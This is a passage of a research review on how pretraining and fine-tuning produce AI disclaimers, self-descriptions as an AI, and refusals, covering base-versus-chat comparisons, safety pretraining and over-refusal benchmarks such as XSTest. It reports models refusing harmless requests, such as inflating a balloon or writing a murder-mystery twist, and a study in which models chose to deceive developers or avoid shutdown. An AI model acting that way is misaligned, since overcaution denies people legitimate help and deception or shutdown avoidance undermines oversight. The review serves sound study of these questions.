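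The weights still contained what the model had learned. AI self-description in raw text remained about three to four times as common as in the base model, and the completion test, which never uses the template, changed nearly 200-fold. These results are compatible because the completion test begins with "As an AI language model", which by itself signals that an assistant is speaking. A bare question in raw text lacks that signal, so the model is less likely to continue as an assistant.

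However, some of the drop may occur because raw text is unusual input for a model fine-tuned on chats. The test therefore shows roughly how much the template contributes, but it can't isolate the effect of training exactly. In practice, the template helps trigger the disclaimers. A developer who tests without it could conclude that a model almost never produces them, while users would see them in a third of its answers to the same questions.

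### Larger models and other developers

Much larger commercial models use nearly the same wording as OLMo 2 1B. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), GPT-4o answered one control prompt with "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience". Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same sentence but called itself "a large language model". These answers show how far the formula has spread, but not which training data it came from.

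DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, compared 115 models in about 40 conversations each. In each conversation, the model had to choose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment, write the piece, and then answer questions about what the activity had been like. Another language model judged whether the first and last answers denied having preferences or experiences. Overall, 11.4 per cent of the first answers and 18 per cent of the last ones contained such denials, but the rates varied widely between developers. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family made them in 82 to 95 per cent of cases and OLMo 2 in 82 to 87 per cent, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 5 per cent in its first answers to 85 per cent in its last.

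Most developers pretrain on much the same public web, so post-training is the simpler explanation for such large differences. But DeTure tested only finished models, and developers select and filter their pretraining text differently. The denial label also covers more than the phrase, since it can include answers that call the question uncertain.

The OLMo 2 result also indicates that a strong tendency to deny isn't limited to very small models. The smallest models in the survey have about 21 billion weights, so this must be the 32B version, which shares its SFT mixture with the 1B model that Šekrst studied.

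Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, instead asked 206 open-weight models to rate 48 statements about themselves, such as "Even little things can make me happy" and "I am tense". Their sample included 67 models in both base and fine-tuned form. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the statements about happiness, warmth and meaning in 62 of the 67, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement with the statements about distress, flaws and ambition rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. Post-training clearly changes how models describe themselves, but it doesn't simply teach them to deny everything.

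The evidence about individual training stages is mixed. Plisiecki and colleagues report that the large changes on the distress scale in OLMo models happened during SFT, which would fit the other findings on OLMo 2. In OLMo 2 13B, however, SFT doubled the score from 0.24 to 0.48, so the model agreed more with statements that it was tense or overwhelmed. Later stages can apparently matter a good deal too, since Olmo 3 32B Think scored 0.46 both after SFT and after preference optimisation, whereas Olmo 3.1 32B Think scored only 0.25 after reinforcement learning.

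In Plisiecki and colleagues' study, the base models also answered in raw text and could only produce numbers, while most of the fine-tuned models used a chat template. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of training from the effect of format. This is a serious problem for the comparison, since the template accounted for most of OLMo 2 1B's self-description.

The two surveys don't seem to measure the same habit. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.44 on the distress scale and OLMo 2 32B 0.41, although Llama and OLMo 2 are at opposite ends of DeTure's ranking. A model that has to answer with a single number can't add a disclaimer, so its questionnaire score may reveal little about how often it would write one.

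Model size may also matter. Among fine-tuned models, Plisiecki and colleagues found that larger ones agreed less with the distress statements (a correlation of −0.42), while the correlation among base models was weak (+0.11). Larger models may learn more from the same examples, or developers may train their flagship models more strictly. If either is true, results from a one-billion-weight model may not apply to the largest assistants. The Allen Institute has also released versions of OLMo 2 32B from after each stage of post-training, so researchers could run the same forty items on them and see whether the phrase appears at the same stage.

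## Base models that refuse before safety training

In 2024, Connor Kissane and three colleagues gave harmful requests to base models, which refused about half of them. Until then, many researchers had assumed that refusals start in fine-tuning, since developers deliberately put them in the SFT examples. OLMo 2 did learn to open with "As an AI language model" in fine-tuning.

### The 2024 experiment

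The team tested base and chat versions of three models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B from Alibaba, Gemma 2 9B from Google, and LLaMA 1 7B from Meta, whose chat version is called Vicuna. On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety test, and the chat models refused 90 per cent. Both groups refused only about 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals were already selective.

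A base model's response depends on the words around the request. Qwen's base model worked well with its chat version's template, so the team used it unchanged. Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its chat template, so the team changed the answering speaker's label from "model" to "assistant" and added colons. For LLaMA, the team put the label "USER" before the request and "ASSISTANT" after it. They left out the introduction normally included in Vicuna's prompt, which describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", because it would have hinted at how the base model should behave.

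An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This method misses refusals worded differently, such as "Why would you want to do that?", and wrongly counts answers that apologize and then give full instructions. The team also checked answers by hand, but the score still can't separate von Recum and colleagues' "cannot" refusals from their "should not" refusals, since either may begin with "I cannot".

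Many of the refusals from Qwen and Gemma read like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 refused about as often, but its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna explained at length why the request was wrong. LLaMA 1 also often gave what the team called "incompetent refusals", replying that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to do it. Sometimes it just repeated the instruction, so some of the difference may be because it is a weaker model.

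The team later checked Pythia 12B, a larger relative of the model Šekrst studied. It refused 13 per cent of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and much of its other output was nonsense. When the team added Vicuna's introduction, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. The team didn't report how it answered harmless requests with that introduction, so it may have become more cautious about harmful requests or simply started refusing requests of any kind.

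### Later measurements

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, applied a similar phrase-matching score to Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The base model refused 21 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A version with only SFT refused 99 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, while Meta's finished chat model refused 98 per cent and none. The SFT version was trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, from which OLMo 2's SFT data also derives. SFT alone was therefore enough to make the model refuse nearly all the harmful requests in this test.

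Du and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not". An answer that began "I don't know how to do that" would count as a refusal, so their 21 per cent figure may include some incompetent refusals too.

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three more base models on BeaverTails, another collection of harmful requests. The table shows their results alongside the others.

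| Base model | Harmful requests refused | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 13% | Kissane and colleagues |
| LLaMA 1 7B | About half | Kissane and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | Yu and colleagues |

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are closely related, yet the refusal rate reported for one is more than twice the other's. Differences in the requests, prompts and scoring could account for much of that gap, and Kissane's team warned that small changes to a prompt can considerably alter a base model's answers. The exact rates and any ranking of the models are therefore unreliable. But every base model tested refused some harmful requests, and the chat versions that researchers also tested refused far more.

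A base model may neither refuse a request nor comply with it. Mistral 7B refused 16 per cent of the requests in BeaverTails but complied with only 42 per cent of those in HarmBench, a different safety test. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the figures suggest that many of its answers did neither.

Studies of models' internals also have mixed results. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that eleven kinds of refusal have distinct internal representations with a shared core. Du and colleagues found that post-training changes how a model represents refusal.

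### Where the refusals could have come from

One explanation is that chatbot transcripts leaked into the pretraining text. Alibaba and Google trained Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when people were already posting its answers online. This would explain why these models' refusals sound like a chatbot's. Leaked transcripts don't explain LLaMA 1's refusals, because all of its web text predates ChatGPT's release and its other sources, such as books and code, are unlikely to contain many ChatGPT refusals. Qi and colleagues had also found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose training text ends in September 2022.

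The refusal rates also make it unlikely that leakage is the main cause. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests and the three models averaged 48 per cent, so the two newer models can't have refused much more often than LLaMA 1. Leakage probably affected the wording of refusals more than their frequency. Šekrst's results are further evidence against simple copying, because the OLMo 2 base model rarely spoke as an AI outside stories about chatbots. However, most of that model's training text also predates ChatGPT.

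Instruction data is a better explanation for Qwen. The Qwen 2 technical report describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into pretraining, as in earlier Qwen models, and using Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. If Qwen 1.5 was trained similarly, that would explain why its base model could follow a chat template. It may also have learned from example refusals, in which case the experiment tested a model that had already had some assistant training. We can't check this because Alibaba hasn't published the data. The explanation is much weaker for Pythia, because its training data, the Pile, predates chatbots like ChatGPT.

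Ordinary human refusals in the training data could be why the older models refuse. Kissane's team came to favour this explanation, guessing that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are very common online. It fits the incompetent refusals of LLaMA 1 and Pythia, which sound more like a forum user who doesn't know the answer than a chatbot enforcing a policy.

This account doesn't explain why base models so rarely refuse harmless requests. If they had learned only that people often say sorry, they should also apologise to someone who wants a cake recipe. They must also have learned something about when people refuse. They may have learned a moral pattern, since people often object when someone asks for help with a crime. Or they may have learned that fewer people online know how to make a bomb than how to bake a cake. Phrase matching can't separate these possibilities,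 but researchers could compare how often base models refuse harmful requests and equally obscure harmless ones.

The word "assistant" may also matter. It appeared in all three base-model prompts, and one reader of the results suggested that a base model would expect a "henchman" to be much less scrupulous. Kissane's team didn't report a comparison of the two words. The closest test is the Pythia check, in which adding a description of a polite AI assistant raised refusals from 13 to 100 per cent. But the description changed the prompt by much more than one word, and without results for harmless requests, the check is weak evidence that the model associates assistants with good conduct.

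*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a hypothesis that would explain why such a label matters. A model can predict text better if it infers what sort of person is writing, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many kinds of speaker. Post-training then builds the assistant from fragments of these characters, and the assistant inherits some of their values. On this view, a base model refuses when the prompt suggests a speaker who would refuse.

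*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some evidence that a refusal before safety training may be closer to what a conscientious employee would say than to an imitation of ChatGPT. Its experiments pushed the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B towards the character of their finished assistants and had them complete descriptions of themselves. The models tended to write as helpful human characters, and the idea of being an AI appears to come later, in post-training. The experiments concerned self-descriptions, though, so they don't establish that those human characters are the source of the refusals.

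### Removing unsafe text and adding safety data

Google also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If a filter removes pages where people help with harmful requests, refusals make up a larger share of what remains. A reader suggested this as the main explanation but soon withdrew the suggestion because LLaMA 1 refused too. Filtering could still have contributed to Gemma's refusals.

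Two studies partly test this. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues rated the text in a web corpus for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, then trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of the corpus. They fine-tuned all the models on data that included safety examples, then gave them ordinary training on school maths, which tends to weaken what a model has learned about safety. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

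| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| Safe text plus rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education texts | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The result is evidence against the idea that filtering produces refusals, but the models tested had already been fine-tuned twice, whereas the Gemma result concerns a base model.

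In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested base models directly. They introduced the same kinds of safety data from the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20 per cent of it, after 60 per cent, or never. Before the safety data was introduced, each model trained only on safe text. Under ordinary sampling, the model that never received the added data was the least safe. This shows that filtering alone works less well than adding safety data, but not whether filtering is worse than doing nothing, because the comparison had no model trained on unfiltered text.

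Both studies measured whether the model produced harmful content, not whether it refused, so a base model that goes off topic passes without refusing.

The added data is relevant to caveats as well as refusals. Maini and colleagues created the refusal dialogues by having a language model turn web text with the two highest harm ratings into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines. The assistant had to explain why the request was inappropriate and, where possible, suggest an alternative. The team often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "student" and "teacher", so that the model trained on the dialogues wouldn't learn refusal from only one pair of labels.

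The team had a language model rewrite less harmful pages, keeping the facts but putting "explicit disclaimers or contextual statements" before sensitive ideas. In one example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child that the picture is "very difficult and sad" before explaining what happened. The rewritten pages total about 100 billion tokens. A developer who pretrains on them is deliberately teaching a base model to give content warnings, so a warning from such a model may come from these pages rather than from ordinary web text or fine-tuning.

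The researchers also scattered a special warning marker, which users never see, through unsafe passages at about 5 per cent of the positions. When the model generated text, a search procedure could then discard continuations that were likely to lead to the marker. With the marker and the search procedure, harmful compliance after the maths training fell to about 8 per cent. It was about 30 per cent when the team introduced the marker only during fine-tuning, so the stage at which the model learned the marker made a large difference in this case.

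The best time to introduce the safety data depends on how the model will be used to generate text. Sam and colleagues found that base models were safest under ordinary sampling when the data was introduced after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. With the search procedure, introducing it from the start worked best, presumably because the model had longer to associate the marker with unsafe text.

Safety data can change a base model's behaviour before any fine-tuning. In Maini and colleagues' tests, an ordinary base model completed 44 per cent of harmful prompts and a safety-pretrained one completed 11 per cent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that adding regular safety reflections to pretraining cut the completion rate from 9.9 to 2.9 per cent, or to 1 per cent in a second version. The ordinary base models' rates differ widely between the two studies on what appears to be the same set of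 prompts, so the reductions within each study are more informative than the absolute rates.

This kind of pretraining may also cause over-refusal, although the evidence conflicts. Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, and Sam and colleagues found that models complied with more everyday requests when the safety data came earlier. But *Beyond Safe Data* describes the finished model from *Safety Pretraining* refusing to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare, and refusing to write an advertisement for nappies because it wouldn't help with children's products. These individual examples don't show how common the problem is.

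*Alignment Pretraining* studied the effect of text about AI. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights, then had them play an AI assistant choosing between two actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31 per cent, while adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, equal to about 1 per cent of the training text, reduced it to 9 per cent. Filtering helped here, unlike in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but adding good examples worked better in both studies.

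The study is good evidence that pretraining can teach a model what to expect of an AI assistant, though it didn't measure refusals. The added documents also reduced misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions about situations the documents hadn't covered. A model could therefore learn how assistants behave from descriptions of them, without transcripts to copy. This broader kind of leakage is harder to rule out than the copying of ChatGPT's phrases. It could affect even models trained before ChatGPT, since people were writing about well-behaved and badly behaved machines long before 2022.

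Post-training can hide such differences without removing them. After fine-tuning with safety examples, all of Maini and colleagues' models complied with almost no harmful requests. The effect of pretraining reappeared only after the maths training, when the ordinary model's compliance rate nearly quadrupled and the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the models differed straight after identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model pretrained with the added documents.

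## Comparing base and chat models word by word

Refusal rates compare whole answers, so they don't show which parts of an answer fine-tuning changes. A chat model that adds a disclaimer to its advice about ibuprofen could differ from its base model in every sentence or at a single word. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) took answers written by chat models and checked at each word whether the base model would have chosen the same word.

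### How the comparison works

The chat model first answers a request, choosing its most probable token each time. For each token in the answer, the researchers then give the base model the same request and the answer up to that point, and note how highly it ranks the chat model's token. If the token is the base model's first choice, the position is "unshifted". If it is the second or third choice, the position is "marginal", because the base model could easily have produced it too. Any lower rank makes the position "shifted". Because the base model always continues the chat model's text, one early disagreement doesn't make every later word count as different.

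Suppose someone asks about taking ibuprofen and paracetamol together, and the chat model answers, "Most adults can take both. However, I'm not a doctor." The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Chat model's word | Probability in chat model | Probability in base model | Rank in base model | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| take | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1 | Unshifted |
| both | 0.55 | 0.25 | 2 | Marginal |
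| However | 0.70 | 0.02 | 8 | Shifted |
| I'm | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | Unshifted |
| not | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 | Unshifted |
| a | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 | Unshifted |
| doctor | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 | Unshifted |

The models' predictions agree on the medical advice. "Both" is marginal only because the base model gives "them" a slightly higher probability, and "them" would mean the same thing. The predictions differ at "However", where the base model is more likely to stop or to continue with something about doses. After that word, the base model's top prediction matches the chat model's all the way to "doctor".

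Lin and colleagues did this for 1,000 requests, 200 of them harmful, with three pairs of models that have seven billion weights each.

| Base model | Chat model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 | Vicuna 1.5 | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral | Mistral Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The categories are coarse. Asked who created Superman, Llama 2 Chat called the two men "American comic book artists and writers". It gave "artists" a probability of 48 per cent and "writers" 45 per cent, while the base model gave "writers" 58 per cent and "artists" 13 per cent. "Artists" therefore counted as a marginal word, although "writers and artists" would have been just as correct.

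### Which words shift

Words that carry facts, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about the smallest breed of dog, were mostly unshifted. Most of the shifted words were stylistic. Some were greetings and thanks, and others were typical of caveats and refusals, including "However", "cannot", "sorry" and the first part of "Remember", which often opens a closing reminder to the user. The researchers didn't report what share of the shifted words belonged to caveats, so the 7.8 per cent for Llama 2 Chat doesn't measure how much caution fine-tuning added.

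Which words shift also depends on the fine-tuning data. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same three categories to models trained on reasoning examples built around computer code. After SFT, 5.5 per cent of positions were shifted, close to the figures for Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, but the typical shifted words were "requested", "allowed", "algorithm" and "grid". So fine-tuning does not inevitably push a model towards disclaimers. It presumably did so in the older chat models because their training examples or raters favoured disclaimers.

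The models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's chosen token ranked on average among the base model's top five, and the base model gave the chosen tokens steadily higher probability as the answer went on. This makes sense because the first few words largely determine what kind of answer follows. An opening caveat like "I'm not a doctor" falls where fine-tuning has the most influence. But this pattern is an average, and fine-tuning can also add a caveat at the end, as the shift at "Remember" shows.

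The base and chat models received different prompts, which weakens the comparison. Each chat model had its official template, which for Llama 2 Chat includes instructions to be safe and not to share false information. The base model had only labels marking the query and the answer. Some of the shift towards "However" and "cannot" may therefore come from those instructions, which could also help explain why Llama 2 Chat has more shifted words than Vicuna. Another possible reason is that Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF as well as SFT, while Vicuna had only SFT. Giving the base and chat models the same instructions would help separate these explanations.

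### Beginning a caveat and continuing it

Someone who thinks disclaimers come from pretraining can point to the last four words of the ibuprofen answer, which the base model would have chosen too. Someone who thinks they come from fine-tuning can point to "However". Each is right about one factor in the same product:

P(disclaimer) = P(it begins) × P(the rest, once it has begun).

With the invented figures, the probability of producing the whole disclaimer is 0.70 × 0.46 = 0.32 for the chat model and 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.004 for the base model. The chat model is 35 times as likely to begin the disclaimer but, once it has begun, only about two and a half times as likely to complete it in those words. In such a case, the wording comes from pretraining, and fine-tuning makes the model use it by default.

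The distinction isn't always this clear in real caveats. In Šekrst's tests of OLMo 2, SFT changed both how often the model described itself as an AI and how it finished "As an AI language model, I don't have".

The share of shifted words also understates how much fine-tuning changes an answer. In the example, "however" is one word in ten, but half of the answer would be missing without it. Researchers can measure a word's influence only by swapping it and letting the model continue from there.

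*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared base models, token by token, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems. Token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at over 83 per cent of positions in one trained model and over 98 per cent in another. Yet inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens while the base model was writing recovered the gains in accuracy, and inserting similarly few of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed them. At the positions that changed most, training had mainly redistributed probability among tokens that were already plausible.

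The experiment did not involve caveats, but it shows that a few words can decide how the rest of an answer goes. SFT changed many more positions than this kind of reinforcement learning did. The finding doesn't extend to RLHF, which rewards whole answers based on what people like about them and so is more likely to change their style.

### Where the base model is unsure

In *NUDGING*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) asked whether the positions where fine-tuning matters can be predicted from the base model alone. They applied Lin and colleagues' definition of a shifted position to larger Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models and to OLMo 7B, using 200 examples each of school maths, general knowledge and open-ended requests.

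The base models had low confidence at most of these positions. On the maths problems, when the first choice of Llama 2 70B had a probability below 0.1, its chat version's choice differed more than 90 per cent of the time. Only 11 per cent of all positions had a first choice with a probability below 0.5, but they included over 80 per cent of the shifted positions. The end of "Most adults can take both" is probably such a position, since a forum post could continue from there in dozens of ways. If so, fine-tuning only has to make the disclaimer the usual choice among many possible continuations, rather than overcome a strong tendency to leave it out.

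Fei and colleagues then built a method on this result. A large base model writes the answer until the probability of its most likely next word falls below a threshold. A small chat model then supplies the next word, and the base model continues. The small model contributes about a tenth of the tokens. The table gives average scores on eleven standard tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Large model | Base model alone | Base model with a small chat model's help | Its own chat version |
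|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 33.8 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12.4 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 28.9 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

GPT-4o also judged the combined models roughly as good as the chat versions on open-ended and harmful requests. This fits the idea that a few words at uncertain points determine whether an answer is cautious. The evidence is weaker for refusals, because a very short one could come entirely from the small chat model. Each time the method uses the small model, that model drafts a few tokens ahead, and if the draft reaches the end of the answer, the method keeps all of it.

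### Imitating a chat model with a prompt

If the base model can already continue in the style of an assistant, a prompt might be enough to make it start that way. Lin and colleagues tested this with their method, URIAL, which leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt contains general instructions adapted from Llama 2 Chat's and, in the standard version, three example requests with answers. One request is for ways to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a refusal that ends with a reminder that violence "is not a solution". Another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and its answer ends with a similar reminder. The third is about renewable energy. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

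GPT-4 scored the answers to ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness and clarity, each from 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the answers to the 200 harmful requests for safety.

| Model and prompt | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, three plain examples | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with three examples | 4.29 | 4.33 |
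| Llama 2 7B, URIAL with eight examples | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama 2 70B, URIAL with one example | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The most informative result comes from the prompt with only one example, about renewable energy. That example contains no refusal or disclaimer, but the larger base model still answered harmful requests almost as safely as its chat version, so it must have learned in pretraining what a careful answer looks like. However, the prompt did ask for careful answers, since its instructions forbid harmful content and allow the assistant to decline controversial topics. The plain examples had no such instructions and were also written in a different style, so the comparison can't show whether the instructions or the style mattered more.

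These scores measure whether an answer avoids harm, which it can do without a caveat. The base model could also have copied closing reminders from the three examples in its prompt. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can reproduce most of a chat model's manner, but not that the base model would add disclaimers in response to the same questions as the chat model. In at least one case, the base model was less cautious and gave a better answer. Llama 2 70B Chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because it might cause harm, while the base model with URIAL suggested ten.

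### Training on answers without their requests

Ordinary SFT teaches a model both what an assistant's answers are like and which answer suits which request. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, separated the two by deleting the requests. In their method, response tuning, each training example is only a marker for the assistant's turn followed by an answer. The model first receives a request when the researchers test it.

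They used response tuning on four base models, training them only on the answers from three public datasets. Human raters found 90 per cent of the answers from Gemma 2 9B acceptable, and 84 per cent of those from the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Models trained on both requests and answers, as in ordinary SFT, were better at following detailed instructions, such as putting keywords after a question when the user asked for that. On a test that breaks requests into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77 per cent of the requirements after ordinary SFT and 69 per cent after response tuning.

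An and colleagues then mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests. Models trained on this mix refused harmful requests far more often than models trained without the refusals. They needed more examples than models trained on pairs to reach nearly the same refusal rates, and they refused harmless requests about as often as those models did. The refusal rates exclude answers that gave the harmful information after a disclaimer, which counted as compliance. Removing the requests from a URIAL prompt also made little difference to the scores, including the safety score.

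A model can learn to refuse from refusals alone, without the requests, and still refuse the appropriate ones. One explanation is that it had already learned in pretraining which requests people object to, which would fit the selective refusals of base models. But the training refusals also included the safety policy behind them, and an answer that declines to help with a weapon gives away much of the missing request. Repeating the experiment with a bare "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would better test what the base model had already learned. The same method could show whether a model trained on answers containing "I'm not a doctor" would use the phrase only for medical questions, but An and colleagues did not study disclaimers.

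### How superficial is alignment?

Lin and colleagues presented their findings as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* had proposed earlier in 2023. The hypothesis is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The LIMA researchers collected 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in one consistent style, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others themselves.

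*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that supporters of the hypothesis have used "superficial" to mean that adapting a model takes few examples, changes few weights or needs only a prompt, while critics have interpreted the undefined word "knowledge" in different ways. The paper measures all three kinds of adaptation by program length, counting prompts, examples and altered weights as information added to the base model. On some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results.

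Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) used a stricter definition in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze all of a base model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and trained that layer to match the chat model's probabilities. The altered model can choose different words, but it processes the text exactly as the base model does. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, with LIMA and URIAL for comparison. A lower harm score is safer.

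| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harm score | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with URIAL | 1.29 | 4.9% | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 4.63 | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with new last layer | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat model | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |

The new last layer made the base model as safe as the chat model on this test. The modified model also solved more maths problems than before, so it can't have been refusing everything. The base model's internal state must therefore already have held enough information to treat harmful requests differently from maths problems. The base and chat models differed most in the first ten or so tokens of an answer. The new layer removed nearly all of the difference in those tokens, but less of it later in the answer.

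Maths was less superficial. In one example, the altered model laid out a sum in tidy steps like the chat model's, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) likewise found that 1,000 examples of a specific task, such as school maths, improved Llama 3 8B on that task much more than LIMA's 1,000 examples did. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

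A shallow change can probably produce some caveats but not others. "I'm not a doctor" needs little more than recognising a medical question. "Probably" is useful only if the model attaches it to its doubtful claims, and that may take more than a new choice of words. The closest evidence is the truthfulness results, which are mixed. The new last layer recovered nearly all of the chat model's improvement at 7B, but only about two thirds at 13B.

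A model can learn an assistant's style without learning even the superficial kind of caution. Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples raised the harm score from 3.84 to 4.63, and from 4.34 to 4.61 in the 13B model. This is probably because the examples mostly taught the model to give helpful answers, which it then gave to harmful requests as well. URIAL, which states the need for safety and includes a refusal, lowered the score with only three examples.

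## Which part of safety training causes refusals of harmless requests

To avoid the loss of safety that LIMA's examples caused, developers add safety examples, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant refuses. These examples can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture that included 256 safety examples, then asked it how to blow up a house and how to blow up a balloon. It refused both requests and advised caution when handling balloons.

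Kim and Kim trained a second version on the same requests, but deleted the stock refusal sentence from every safety answer and kept the explanation of why the request was harmful. This version gave steps for inflating the balloon but still withheld instructions for the house.

### How XSTest and OKTest measure over-refusal

The standard test is XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote by hand. It has 250 harmless questions that sound like harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some describe violence in a game or a sport, and others ask for private details of fictional characters. Another 200 questions are harmful versions of these with as few words changed as possible, such as "kill a person" instead of "kill a Python process". The harmful questions are needed because a model that answers everything would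 get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. The table shows how models from 2023 handled the harmless questions. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation.

| Model | Fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
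| Llama 2 70B Chat, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt halved its refusals of harmless requests, so training accounted for a good part of the problem but not all of it. Mistral refused few harmless requests, but this is less impressive because without a safety prompt it also complied with very harmful ones.

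Partial refusals can be hard to distinguish from caveats. When asked about good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 said that it could not promote harmful or illegal activities and then listed ways to pass the time, so the user got an answer with a useless caveat in front of it.

OKTest works in much the same way. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, listed over a thousand harmful words, had GPT-4 write harmless questions containing such words, and checked the questions by hand. The finished test has 300 questions. Llama 2's chat models refused 46 to 57 per cent of them, while GPT-4 refused 15 per cent and Mistral refused 7 per cent.

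Röttger and colleagues blamed these refusals on "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of the rest of the sentence. Shi and colleagues found some support for this in two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Vicuna. They had the models classify sentences as safe or unsafe, and estimated how much the alarming word contributed to the classification. It contributed about as much in harmless sentences as in harmful ones, and more when a system prompt stressed safety. But classifying a sentence is a different task from answering it, so this is only indirect evidence about refusals.

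### Splitting the refusal from the reason

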